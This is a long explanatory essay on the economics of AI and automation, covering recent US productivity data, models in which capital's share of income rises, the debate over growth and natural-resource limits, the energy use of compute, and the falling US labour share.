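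Research has weak links too, if some steps in making a discovery are hard to speed up. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports this argument from Jones, along with a newer model in which growth explodes despite the bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI's capabilities, but they consider growth of 4 to 5% a year a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than growth above 10%. For growth to exceed 10%, they write, several things would have to happen at once. For example, automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on whatever machines make, which the cost disease prevents. Growth of 4 to 5% would roughly double output in 15 years, and it is slow only by the standards of AI company leaders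 such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has suggested 10 to 15%.

### Why adoption takes time

Even cheap and capable machines raise output only after firms have reorganised around them. When factories replaced steam engines with electric motors, they became only slightly more efficient at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their layouts. Barr cites evidence that productivity in manufacturing firms follows a J-curve when they adopt AI, falling at first because adjusting is costly and rising later for those that persist.

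At the end of 2025, many firms were using AI, but often only in a limited way. In a US Census Bureau survey, 17% of businesses reported using it, as did about 30% of those with more than 250 employees. A McKinsey survey of mostly large firms found 88% using it somewhere in the business, but most of them were still experimenting. Barr notes that some firms have abandoned their trials.

### The American acceleration of 2026

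US output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. BLS first estimated 3.6%, then raised the figure mostly because it revised output upward. An annualised rate assumes one quarter's pace continues for a full year, so it swings widely. Over the whole year, output per hour rose 2.4%, only slightly above the average since 2019.

Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the figures for jobs, productivity or inflation, Fortune (2026) reported. The best-known advocate of the view that AI is behind recent productivity growth is Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. In February 2026 the Labor Department cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The economy had kept growing, so each worker must have produced more, and Brynjolfsson wrote that the AI take-off was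 finally visible. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports his estimate that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the ten-year average, and notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm.

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks most of the gains predate the AI boom. In *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026), he attributes them to a decade of older automation, capital spending, and firms hiring less after overstaffing in the pandemic. Barr similarly points to a shortage of workers, which pushed firms to invest in labour-saving equipment, and a surge of new businesses, which added competition. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics told Marketplace (*Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up*, 2026) that investment in equipment and research helped, and that people who stay longer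 in a job get better at it.

The timing supports Daco's view, since output per hour has grown at about the same rate since 2019 and generative AI reached the public only in late 2022. But AI may have replaced some other source of growth that was fading. Barr remarks that economies may need new inventions just to keep productivity growing at its usual pace. If Daco and Barr are right, much of the growth still came from automation, but of an older kind.

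We can't tell from the figures how much AI has added. The gain of 0.1 points a year that the Congressional Budget Office estimates would be too small to detect in a series that BLS can revise by 1.3 points in a month. The extreme scenario's average gain of 2 points a year should eventually show up, though most of it would come late in the decade.

A breakdown by industry would help, because AI use is highest in information, finance and professional services. BLS's quarterly release covers only broad sectors. In manufacturing, where most industrial robots work, output per hour fell by 0.1% over the year and has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019, while in nonfinancial corporations it rose by 5.0% over the year. Guessing which industries are behind the gains is risky, because much of America's productivity revival in the 1990s came from retail rather than Silicon Valley, according to The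 Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

### What GDP leaves out

Productivity figures miss some gains. GDP values things at the price people pay, so a free map, search engine or chatbot adds almost nothing to it directly, however useful it is. For similar reasons, Moll and Imas expect GDP to miss part of what AI does for people's welfare.

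One way to value a free service is to ask how much money people would accept to go without it. In a 2019 study, Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers offered people money to give up Facebook for a month, and the median user wanted about $48. That is roughly $580 a year, or 1% of US GDP per person at the time. Acemoglu forecasts that AI will raise GDP by about as much over a decade, so free services could matter a good deal if the low forecasts are right.

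But adding the $580 to income would be a mistake, because people usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and giving up Facebook is harder while friends are still there. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, and those who left reported feeling slightly better.

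## The case that the gains go to the owners of capital

Automation could greatly raise output and still leave most people no richer, if the extra income goes to whoever owns the machines. The best-known account of how that might happen is *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which predates modern AI. In it, the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth concentrates from one generation to the next unless wars, spendthrift heirs or strong redistribution break up large fortunes.

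### How fortunes outgrow savings

In Piketty's account, the rich save a larger share of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on what they save. A large fund can hire better managers and make investments that small savers can't. Piketty found that, among American universities, the biggest endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010.

When a family lives off its wealth, that wealth grows at the rate of return times the share of the income saved. Suppose one family earns 6% a year on its wealth and saves 60% of that income, while another earns 4% and saves 20%. The first family's wealth grows by 3.6% a year and the second's by 0.8%. After 30 years, the first has 2.9 times its original wealth and the second has 1.3 times, so the ratio between them has more than doubled.

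Unequal wealth makes incomes very unequal only if wealth brings in a large share of all income. Trammell and Patel point out that two private firms produce 60 to 80% of America's carrots, which hardly matters for inequality because carrots account for so little of national income. Piketty's argument therefore also depends on capital's share of income staying high as the rich accumulate more capital.

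That depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, since capital's share falls as machines accumulate when $\sigma$ is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. If $\sigma$ is low enough, even the owners' total income falls. In a competitive economy with a fixed number of workers and a labour share $\lambda$, a 1% rise in the capital stock changes the owners' total income by

$$1 - \frac{\lambda}{\sigma}$$

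per cent. With a labour share of 60% and a $\sigma$ of 0.5, 10% more capital lowers the owners' total income by 2%. Trammell and Patel compare this to oasis owners who keep digging until the desert is a swamp and their water is nearly worthless. If $\sigma$ is 2, the same extra capital raises the owners' income by 7%. So when $\sigma$ is below 1, saving by the rich tends to correct the inequality it causes.

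### Why Piketty was probably wrong about the past

Piketty thought that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour had been above 1 for centuries. His evidence was that Britain and France had unusually little capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century, and that capital's share of income dipped at the same time. With an elasticity below 1, that share should have risen.

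Trammell and Patel agree with the critics. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital doesn't easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They also argue that if machines could have multiplied without workers, better technology would have kept speeding up growth, but the richest economies have grown at a fairly steady rate.

The economist Matthew Rognlie disputed the British and French evidence. According to Trammell and Patel, he found in 2014 that the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions in both countries once the figures excluded housing and properly accounted for depreciation and changes in the price of capital goods. Excluding housing matters because a house doesn't help anyone work, so there is no reason to expect it to complement labour.

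Depreciation matters because owners can't spend the income that replaces worn-out machines. Suppose the capital stock is worth three years of output and earns 13% a year, of which 5 points cover wear and tear. Of every 100 units of output, capital earns 39, and 15 of those replace worn-out capital. Owners keep the other 24, which is 28% of the 85 units left after depreciation. If the stock grows to four and a half years of output and its return falls to 9.5%, with the same rate of wear and tear, capital's share of output rises to 43%, but owners' share of income after depreciation falls to 26%.

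### Why Piketty may be right about the future

Trammell and Patel think this self-correction will fail under full automation, meaning a world where capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, and could even earn high wages, but production wouldn't need them. Robots would stay useful as they multiplied, and the capital share would rise towards 100%. Trammell and Patel don't say when this will happen.

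The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth, and its coefficient would rise to about 0.75.

But people own different assets. Property, typically the family home, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house doesn't help make robots or computers. Company shares, which should gain most, belong mainly to the rich. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone from then on saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich instead kept saving at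 higher rates and earning higher returns, inequality would keep growing, and Trammell and Patel see a worldwide progressive tax on capital as almost the only way to stop it.

Trammell and Patel expect the gap in returns to persist partly because growth is moving into private companies, whose shares most people can't buy. Private companies held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19%. Much of their value lies in secret technology, which large investors can examine and small ones can't. Founders who start with little still displace some old fortunes, but they would stop doing so if AI systems founded the companies and existing owners held the AI. Trammell and Patel concede that AI could also help small investors by making private companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

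Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up. Over about the past 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines and methods make their underused labour much more productive. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 2021 that this catch-up stops when machines can replace the workers. Countries' incomes would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. Oil or minerals would help some poor countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

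### What the poorer half would need

A rising capital share can greatly reduce the share of income that goes to people who live mainly on wages. Suppose the poorer half of the population earns 25% of all labour income and 2.5% of all capital income. When the capital share is 40%, the poorer half receives $0.6 \times 25 + 0.4 \times 2.5 = 16$% of all income. When it is 80%, they receive $0.2 \times 25 + 0.8 \times 2.5 = 7$%. Output must then be about 2.3 times as large (16/7) for them to be no worse off.

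| Capital share | Poorer half's share of all income | Output needed for their income to stand still |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 1 |
| 60% | 11.5% | 1.4 times |
| 80% | 7% | 2.3 times |
| 100% | 2.5% | 6.4 times |

With a constant population and the recent US growth rate of 2.7% a year, output would take 31 years to grow 2.3 times. If the capital share rose to 80% over those 31 years, the poorer half would have gained nothing from the growth. But if full automation raised growth to 20% a year, output would be 6.4 times as large in about ten years, and after that the poorer half would be better off than before, though far behind the owners of capital.

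The average for the bottom half doesn't show that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If the capital share reached 100%, growth alone would do nothing for them, because they would have no income from work or capital.

### When the return on wealth stays up

The example also assumes that each group keeps owning the same fraction of the capital. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) models how automation changes ownership, and its result undercuts the best argument that automation raises pay. That argument holds only if the price of hiring machines falls back to its old level as people invest more. In standard models it does, because households save until the return on wealth is back where it began.

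Moll and colleagues assume instead that every year a fraction $p$ of households lose or use up their wealth, for example because a business fails or an heir spends everything. Others have to build new fortunes out of wages, and they do so only if the return is high enough. In the simplest version of the model, the return on wealth is

$$r = \rho + \theta\, p\, \alpha$$

where $\rho$ is the rate at which people discount the future, $\theta$ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time, and $\alpha$ is the capital share after depreciation. With the values that Moll and colleagues use, $p = 4.5\%$ and $\theta = 2$, a 10-point rise in the capital share raises the return by 0.9 points for good. With $p = 0$ it doesn't rise at all, and workers get the whole gain.

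Small changes in the return matter because automation's savings are often small too. Whatever firms save goes either to workers or to the owners of machines:

$$\text{cost saving} = \lambda \times \text{rise in wages} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{rise in the hire price of machines}$$

with everything in per cent. In the economy of a hundred tasks, a machine that halved the cost of one task saved firms 0.69% and eventually raised wages by 1.2%. That whole rise disappears if machines end up just 1.7% dearer to hire.

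Moll and colleagues then applied a fuller version of the model to the United States between 1980 and 2014. They assumed that automation of routine jobs caused the entire fall in the labour share and made each automated task 30% cheaper. In the model, productivity rises by only about 2%, and the average wage hardly changes. Wages fall by 10% for workers a quarter of the way up the pay scale and rise by 7% for those near the top. Total incomes fall by 5 to 10% in the poorer half and rise by 55% for the richest 0.1%. In a standard model with the same automation, every group gains between 10 and 18%.

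These are the effects of automation alone, so they don't mean that actual pay fell by 10%. The assumption about the labour share favours the theory, since growing market power probably explains part of the fall. Moll and colleagues acknowledge that higher profit margins or lower taxes on capital would have raised top incomes in the same way. Their best evidence for the mechanism is that investors' returns have risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since the 1980s, even though the return on safe assets has fallen.

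Moll and colleagues also show that a higher capital share adds little to the income share of the very rich if the distribution of capital ownership stays the same. In 1980 the top 1% of earners received about 15% of capital income and 8% of labour income, so each extra point of capital share would have added 0.07 points to their share of all income. Their share rose by 10 points between 1980 and 2012, but even a 40-point rise in the capital share would have added less than 3 points.

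Ownership changes in the model because a higher return lets the luckiest fortunes compound faster. In the simplest version, where everyone earns the same wage, the top 1% receive a fraction $0.01^{1-\alpha}$ of all income, which is 6% when the capital share $\alpha$ is 40% and 40% when it is 80%. The levels aren't realistic, since the top 1% already receive far more than 6%, but the steep rise suggests that the table for the poorer half may understate their losses.

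### Where the capital share might stop

Albrecht accepts that AI may make it much easier to substitute machines for people, which would raise capital's share of income. But a share of 70% is very different from one near 100%. Labour's share vanishes only if machines can replace people perfectly at everything, or if capital grows without limit relative to labour. Capital can grow without limit only if an additional machine always earns enough to cover its depreciation and reward people for saving, however many machines already exist.

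The condition can be put in numbers. Let $h$ be the yearly earnings per dollar that investors require, and $m$ the earnings that machines would still bring in if there were endlessly many of them. With a constant elasticity above 1, the capital share rises until it reaches

$$\left(\frac{m}{h}\right)^{\sigma - 1}$$

and it approaches 100% only if $m$ is at least as large as $h$. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year and that savers might want another 3%, which makes $h$ 33%. If $m$ is 25% and $\sigma$ is 2, the capital share stops at 76%. With depreciation of only 10%, $h$ would be 13% and nothing would stop it.

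Albrecht argues that rapid progress makes machines obsolete sooner, so the progress that makes them better substitutes for people also raises the return that investors need. This probably delays the outcome more than it prevents it. A chip loses 30% of its value in a year mostly because the same money now buys a better one, so each dollar saved buys more computing capacity than before. If that continues, the earnings per dollar of new machines keep rising and eventually exceed 33%. A shortage of land or energy, which Albrecht also mentions, would be a firmer limit.

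### Would ownership still matter?

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that a scenario in which the gains go to the owners of capital is coherent. He argues that if robots can do every job, they can do every job for everyone, and it hardly matters who owns them once all material wants are met. But the owners of robots that could build everyone a house won't necessarily provide one to people who can't pay. Abundance would lower prices, which would help anyone with a small income, but people without wealth would still need wages or transfers.

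Thompson also finds it odd that such powerful AI would remain under human control and the property laws of 2025. This is a better objection to the prediction that the heirs of today's rich will own nearly everything, but it gives workers little comfort. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, note that inequality among a country's residents is the same whether income goes to foreign owners or to autonomous AI systems. Thompson also expects people to invent new kinds of work and to keep wanting things made by other people, which would leave labour some share of income.

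### Must wealth keep concentrating?

Several models from 2026 test parts of this argument, and they differ mainly in their assumptions about saving and ownership. Growiec and colleagues also conclude that the capital share approaches 100% once AI can do all essential work. In their model, the gains go to the owners of computers and robots rather than software, because physical machines become the scarce input. They assume that inequality within each kind of income stays constant, so total inequality rises as income moves from wages to capital and then levels off.

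*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy in which a country's residents own the AI and receive its profits in proportion to the shares they hold. The gap between the richest 10% and everyone else widens, but the share of the richest 1% hardly changes. Profits go only to people who own shares, which moves them ahead of people who don't, but the largest fortunes outgrow the rest only if returns or saving also differ.

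Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask whether owners of capital could finance continued automation alone. Until they can, automation relies partly on workers' savings while reducing the wages that those savings come from. In an earlier model by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff, this loss of savings reduces later investment. Edhan and Hellman use "breakaway" for the point where owners' savings cover all the investment that further automation requires. If owners save 40% of their income and that investment is worth 24% of output, breakaway comes when capital's share of output reaches 60%.

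Breakaway doesn't determine what happens to workers. As AI capacity grows, total labour income falls if AI replaces people easily and rises if it doesn't. Near full automation, total labour income can fall because fewer jobs remain, even as average pay in those jobs rises. Ray and Mookherjee (2021) had already shown that, under some conditions, capital accumulation alone can keep pushing down labour's share of income.

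Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, adds a role for beliefs. AI moves income to owners, who save more, and their saving builds up capital and lowers the interest rate. The economy can settle at a high level of capital that sustains itself, but it can also stay at a low one, even with high-saving owners. Moving from low to high requires a period when optimism raises share prices, and the extra capital can remain after prices fall.

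*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) compares a bad case, where few people own the gains and displaced workers struggle to retrain, with a good case that has broader ownership and larger productivity gains. Automation lowers total consumption and the capital stock in the bad case and raises both in the good one. The bad case is a stress test in which automation raises general productivity by about 9% but triples the rate at which existing machines lose value, so it isn't surprising that the capital stock shrinks. The cases also differ in more than ownership, and consumption rises substantially if AI instead helps low-skilled workers to move up. Using data on AI adoption, investment, pay, share ownership and spending, Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between the two cases.

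## Two views on whether growth needs more energy and materials

Machines take energy and materials to build and run. If output can't grow without more of them, automation will make people richer only for as long as those supplies keep growing. Economists have argued about this since 1972, when *The Limits to Growth*, a report by Donella Meadows and colleagues, suggested that continued growth could end in ecological collapse. Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz answered with models in which consumption need never fall, even though resources are finite. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen thought they had ignored physics. Couix (2019) follows the dispute up to the late 1990s in *Natural resources in the theory of production* and concludes that neither side proved its claim.

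### Why output might grow without more resources

GDP measures value, and people can make a product more valuable without making it heavier. Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, gives the example of drinks cans, which contained far less aluminium than they had a few years earlier. Statistical work that once took pounds of calculating machines now takes a calculator weighing a few ounces.

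Prices encourage such savings. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so firms use less of it, switch to aluminium or recycle more. Stiglitz accepts that markets do this badly when nobody pays for the damage, as with pollution, and wants governments to correct those failures.

Spending may also shift towards services, which usually take fewer resources per dollar than goods. That slows the growth of resource use but doesn't stop it. Suppose half of spending goes on goods, and a dollar of services takes a fifth as many resources as a dollar of goods. If output doubles and all the growth is in services, resource use still rises by a third. To keep it flat, firms would also have to produce the same goods and services with a quarter fewer resources.

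In his 1992 lecture *An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability*, Solow argued that each generation owes the next the capacity to live equally well. He thought this included preserving irreplaceable places like Yosemite, but not any particular mine or oilfield. A generation that burns oil can make up for it by leaving factories, knowledge or skills of the same value. Economists call this Hartwick's rule. A society can keep consumption constant if it invests all the income that comes from the scarcity of its resources.

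Ecomodernists, who want to use technology to reduce humanity's demands on nature, share this optimism. Many of them write for the Breakthrough Institute, a research centre in California. Andrew McAfee, a researcher at MIT, argued in *More from Less* (2019) that competition and better technology have already led Americans to use less of many materials while their economy grew.

### Why it might need more

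Georgescu-Roegen started from thermodynamics. Nobody can create or destroy energy, but every use of it turns some into a form that can do no more work, usually heat at the temperature of the surroundings. He thought that matter degrades in a similar way, and described the economy as a process that turns useful resources into waste. Technology can make the process more efficient, but only up to a limit. For example, an engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 can turn at most half of that heat into work.

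Couix points out that this limit applies to heat engines and doesn't carry over easily to other production, such as getting oil out of the ground. It also doesn't determine how much economic value people can get from a given amount of energy.

Herman Daly, a former student of Georgescu-Roegen, based his argument on mass instead. A factory's products and waste together weigh as much as the materials that went in. Daly joked that in Solow and Stiglitz's models a cook could bake a cake a thousand times bigger with the same ingredients by stirring faster and using bigger bowls and ovens.

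Stiglitz replied that economists measure output by the value of the services it provides, not by weight. Daly answered in Economic Reform Australia's *Moving from a failed growth economy to steady state economy* that multiplying tons of steel by dollars per ton gives a figure in dollars, but the steel is still there. Robert Ayres, another ecological economist, took a middle position. Every service has a material base, but Ayres saw no finite limit on the services people can get from a given material, because they can reuse, renovate and recycle it. This seems the most defensible position on materials, but it helps less with energy, because nobody can recycle dispersed heat.

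The pessimists' other argument is older. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that better steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power cheaper. This is the rebound effect at its strongest. Let $\eta$ be the useful work that a machine does per unit of energy, and $\varepsilon$ the percentage by which people use more of that work when it becomes 1% cheaper. If the price of energy doesn't change and energy is the only cost, energy use $E$ follows

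$$E \propto \eta^{\,\varepsilon-1}$$

When efficiency doubles and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, energy use falls by 29%, not the 50% an engineer would predict. When $\varepsilon$ is 1.5, energy use rises by 41%. People also spend the money they save on other things that take energy, so the economy-wide rebound can be larger than the formula gives.

Jason Hickel, an anthropologist, and Giorgos Kallis, an ecological economist, accept that technology saves resources, but argue in *Is Green Growth Possible?* that it has done this much too slowly. Hickel's essay *The Magical Thinking of Ecomodernism* (Resilience, 2018) puts global material use at about 85 billion tons a year, 70% above what he considers sustainable, and cites United Nations projections of at least 132 billion tons by 2050.

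Those figures imply a sustainable level of 50 billion tons. To reach it by 2050, the world would have had to cut material use by about 1.6% a year from 2018. If the world economy grows 3% a year, output per ton would have to rise by 4.7% a year, compared with 1.6% a year under the projection of 132 billion tons.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Green Growth Is Still Possible* objects that Hickel is wrong to focus on the total weight of materials people use. A ton of gravel counts for as much as a ton of coal in that total, though burning the coal does far more harm. This is a good objection if the aim is to protect the environment, but it doesn't show that an economy can grow without using more resources.

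Daly wanted a steady-state economy, with a constant population and a constant stock of physical wealth. People could still become better off by getting more out of the same resources. In *Top 10 Policies for a Steady State Economy*, from the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy (CASSE), Daly first proposes capping how much of each basic resource firms may extract, or how much they may pollute. The government would auction tradable quotas and redistribute the revenue. A cap also prevents rebound in whatever it covers, because total use can't exceed the cap, however cheap a service becomes.

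Georgescu-Roegen thought that even a steady-state economy couldn't last, because the Earth's matter is finite and degrades with use. Hickel and Kallis favour degrowth, in which rich countries deliberately use less energy and material and keep people's lives good through shorter working hours and better public services instead of higher output.

### Can capital replace the resources it is made of?

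Solow and Stiglitz's optimism rests on a production function with a resource input:

$$Y = K^{\alpha} R^{\beta} L^{\gamma}, \qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma = 1$$

In a competitive economy, the exponents are the shares of output that go to capital, resources and labour. Solow chose this form because it makes the problem neither trivial nor hopeless. Production stops without resources, but output per unit of resources can rise without limit as capital grows. If output per unit of resources had a limit, a finite stock of resources could yield only a finite amount of output, and consumption would eventually have to fall to zero.

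If capital's share is 30% and the resource share is 5%, firms that halve their resource use need only 12% more capital to keep output the same, since $2^{0.05/0.30} \approx 1.12$.

Solow showed that, with a constant population and no technical progress, consumption can stay constant forever if $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. Hartwick's rule explains why. If people invest the resource share of a constant output, capital grows by $\beta Y$ every year, and resource use can fall along the path

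$$R_t = R_0\left(1 + \frac{\beta Y}{K_0}\,t\right)^{-\alpha/\beta}$$

The total over all future years is finite only if $\alpha/\beta$ is above 1.

If the capital stock is initially worth three years of output, reserves equal to 12 years of present use would last forever. After a century, the economy would have 2.7 times as much capital and produce the same output with 1/360 of the resources.

Stiglitz found that consumption per person can stay constant if $n < g_A/\beta$, where $n$ is the rate of population growth, $g_A$ is the rate of technical progress and $\beta$ is the resource share. With progress of 1% a year and a resource share of 5%, the population could grow by almost 20% a year. With a constant population, any progress is enough. Stiglitz later wrote that nobody takes the infinite horizon of such models seriously, and that they are meant for the next 50 to 60 years. Several participants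 in the debate thought this was an after-the-fact excuse.

We should not expect more machines alone to let real factories run on 1/360 of their present resources. The function permits this only because its elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. *Can the World Get Along Without Natural Resources?* (Fix, 2020) takes its title from a 1974 remark by Solow, who answered that it can, in effect, if other inputs replace resources very easily. The table compares elasticities of 1 and 0.5, with the same cost shares and a fixed workforce.

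| Resource use, compared with today | Capital needed for the same output, elasticity 1 | Capital needed, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.02 times | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 1.12 times | 1.2 times |
| 25% | 1.26 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 1.31 times | 3 times |
| 10% | 1.47 times | impossible |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no amount of capital alone can maintain current output once resource use falls to a seventh of today's level. Unlimited capital and labour together could raise output per unit of resources to at most 20 times its current level.

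The two economies look almost the same until resource use has fallen far, so it is hard to tell them apart using data from economies that have made modest savings. Solow and Stiglitz cited estimates by William Nordhaus and James Tobin that put the elasticity above 1. Stiglitz admitted that pessimists could reply that the elasticity falls as resources become scarcer, and suggested testing for that. Couix objects that past data can't be used to settle how production would work with much smaller resource flows.

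Georgescu-Roegen also argued that building ever more capital would exhaust the resources. Couix answers that the models already account for this, because machines are part of output, and producing output takes resources. But the models also allow machines to be made with ever fewer resources. If every machine needs some minimum amount of metal, the number of machines can't grow without limit, and capital can't replace resources indefinitely.

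Wear and tear causes a similar problem, because Solow's model assumes capital lasts forever. If capital wears out at a rate $\delta$ a year and annual output is $Y$, the stock can't stay above $Y/\delta$, since replacing old machines would take more than the whole of output. At 10% a year, that limit is ten years' output. Resource use then can't keep falling towards zero while output holds steady, so without technical progress a finite stock of resources runs out.

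Solow seems to have later accepted part of this. In 2009 he wrote that it is more realistic to think about how an economy moves to renewable energy such as sunlight than about how it can stretch a finite stock forever. Couix reads this as something like a concession. Sunlight won't run out, so the limit becomes how many panels, cables and batteries people can build to use it, and building them takes land and metal.

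The elasticity also affects the rebound. If the price of energy stays the same and energy is a small part of costs, a 1% gain in efficiency changes firms' energy use by about $\sigma - 1$ per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling efficiency cuts energy use by about 28%. With an elasticity of 1, as in Solow and Stiglitz's function, doubling efficiency raises energy use by about 4%, because output grows.

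This is a problem for both sides. If capital replaces resources as easily as optimists think, efficiency gains alone won't reduce resource use, and only a higher resource price or a cap will. If capital is a poor replacement, as pessimists think, much of the resource saving from firms' efficiency gains should last. Pessimists can still argue that households may buy a lot more of whatever becomes cheaper.

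### Automation and the energy it uses

Automation replaces physical effort and attention with electricity and equipment. The workers a machine replaces still eat, heat their homes and travel, so the machine's electricity adds to total energy use unless the machine saves energy elsewhere.

Automation often saves some energy and materials. Software can plan shorter delivery routes, and sensors can turn off heating in empty rooms. If the shirt workshop buys a cutting machine that reduces wasted cloth from 15% to 10%, each shirt takes 5.6% less cloth. But if the shirts become cheaper and customers buy 6% more of them, the workshop uses about as much cloth as before, plus the machine's electricity.

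With artificial intelligence, growth comes largely from adding compute, the capacity to carry out computations. An economy that grows this way needs more energy and hardware instead of more workers, unless efficiency keeps pace. Energy use is the number of computations multiplied by the energy each one takes. If computations grow 50% a year and energy per computation falls 30% a year, energy use changes by a factor of

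$$1.5 \times 0.7 = 1.05$$

so it grows 5% a year. After ten years, the economy does 58 times as many computations with 1.6 times as much energy. To keep energy use flat, energy per computation would have to fall by a third each year.

| Yearly growth in computations | Yearly fall in energy per computation | Yearly change in energy use | Energy use after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% | none | same as today |
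| 50% | 30% | +5% | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 20% | +20% | 6.2 times |
| 100% | 30% | +40% | 29 times |

Small changes in these rates make a large difference within a decade, so long-range forecasts of AI's energy use are very uncertain. The rates also depend on each other, since more efficient chips make computing cheaper and people then use more of it. If energy were the only cost, and cheaper computing the only reason for the 50% growth, $\varepsilon$ would be about 1.14. Because this is above 1, better chips would be raising energy use, as Jevons thought better steam engines did.

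More compute takes hardware as well as energy. If newer equipment raises the number of computations the average chip does by 35% a year, increasing total compute by 50% a year still requires 11% more chips each year, plus replacements for those that fail.

Physics limits how little energy ordinary computing can use. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Today's chips use far more. But if they use 100,000 times the minimum, and energy use per computation falls 30% a year, they would reach that minimum in about 32 years, well within Stiglitz's 50 to 60. After that, energy use would grow as fast as the number of computations, unless engineers found ways to compute while erasing less.

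For any resource, absolute decoupling requires resource productivity, or output per unit of the resource, to grow faster than output. In growth rates,

$$g_R \approx g_Y - g_{Y/R}$$

The same condition applies to an economy that runs on compute. Restrepo's work on a world where machines can do all essential tasks implies that output there eventually grows in proportion to compute, so energy productivity grows as fast as computations per unit of energy. If energy per computation falls 30% a year, energy productivity rises about 43% a year. If computations and output grow 50% a year, energy use still grows 5% a year, and the economy achieves only relative decoupling.

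## Whether pay has kept up with productivity

In the United States, average pay kept up with output per hour until about 2000 and has fallen behind since. Typical workers' pay began to fall behind about two decades earlier. The size of the gap depends on how one measures pay, output and prices, and some economists think that better measures would remove much of it.

### The American labour share since 1947

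The average wage is the labour share times output per hour, so it keeps up with productivity only while the labour share holds steady. In the US the share held nearly steady for half a century, falling by about 2 percentage points in total between 1947 and the turn of the century, according to the BLS economists Giandrea and Sprague (2017) in *Estimating the U.S. labor share*. It was still 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information (2026), and most of the fall came after that.

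| Quarter | Labour share, US nonfarm business |
|---|---|
| Early 1947 | about 66% |
| Fourth quarter of 1973 | 64.3% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| Fourth quarter of 2011 | 56.0% |
| Third quarter of 2016 | 58.4% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 53.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

The figures come from different releases, and BLS revises them often. BLS first estimated the latest figure at 53.0%. The 2025 figure, which Fortune (2026) reported, was itself a record low at the time.

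If labour's share were still 63.9% and output per hour were the same as today, an average hour's pay would buy 21% more of what businesses produce. The falling share has reduced the growth of average pay by about 0.7 percentage points a year since 2000, compared with less than 0.1 points a year before that.

Recessions don't explain the labour share's latest low. Giandrea and Sprague found that the share typically drops by about 1.3 points in the three quarters after a recession ends and then levels out, but the last American recession ended in 2020.

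Pay also lagged during the recent revival in productivity. According to the BLS, output per hour rose by 7.7% between 2022 and 2025, and real hourly pay by 3.7%. About half of the shortfall came in 2023, when consumer prices rose almost as fast as wages.

### What counts as pay and as output

The BLS measure of pay includes wages, bonuses, tips, employers' contributions to pensions and health insurance, and most of the stock options that employees cash in.

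The BLS figure is labour's share of nonfarm business output, measured as value added, which was about 76% of GDP in 2025. It leaves out government, charities, farms and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, though news reports often call it labour's share of GDP.

Labour's share depends heavily on what we count as income. In 2019 American employers paid their staff \$11.4 trillion, which was 53% of GDP. The share rises to 62% if we leave out production taxes and the income of the self-employed, which are hard to divide between labour and capital, and to about 76% if we also leave out depreciation. We can therefore judge whether pay is keeping up only by following the trend in a single measure.

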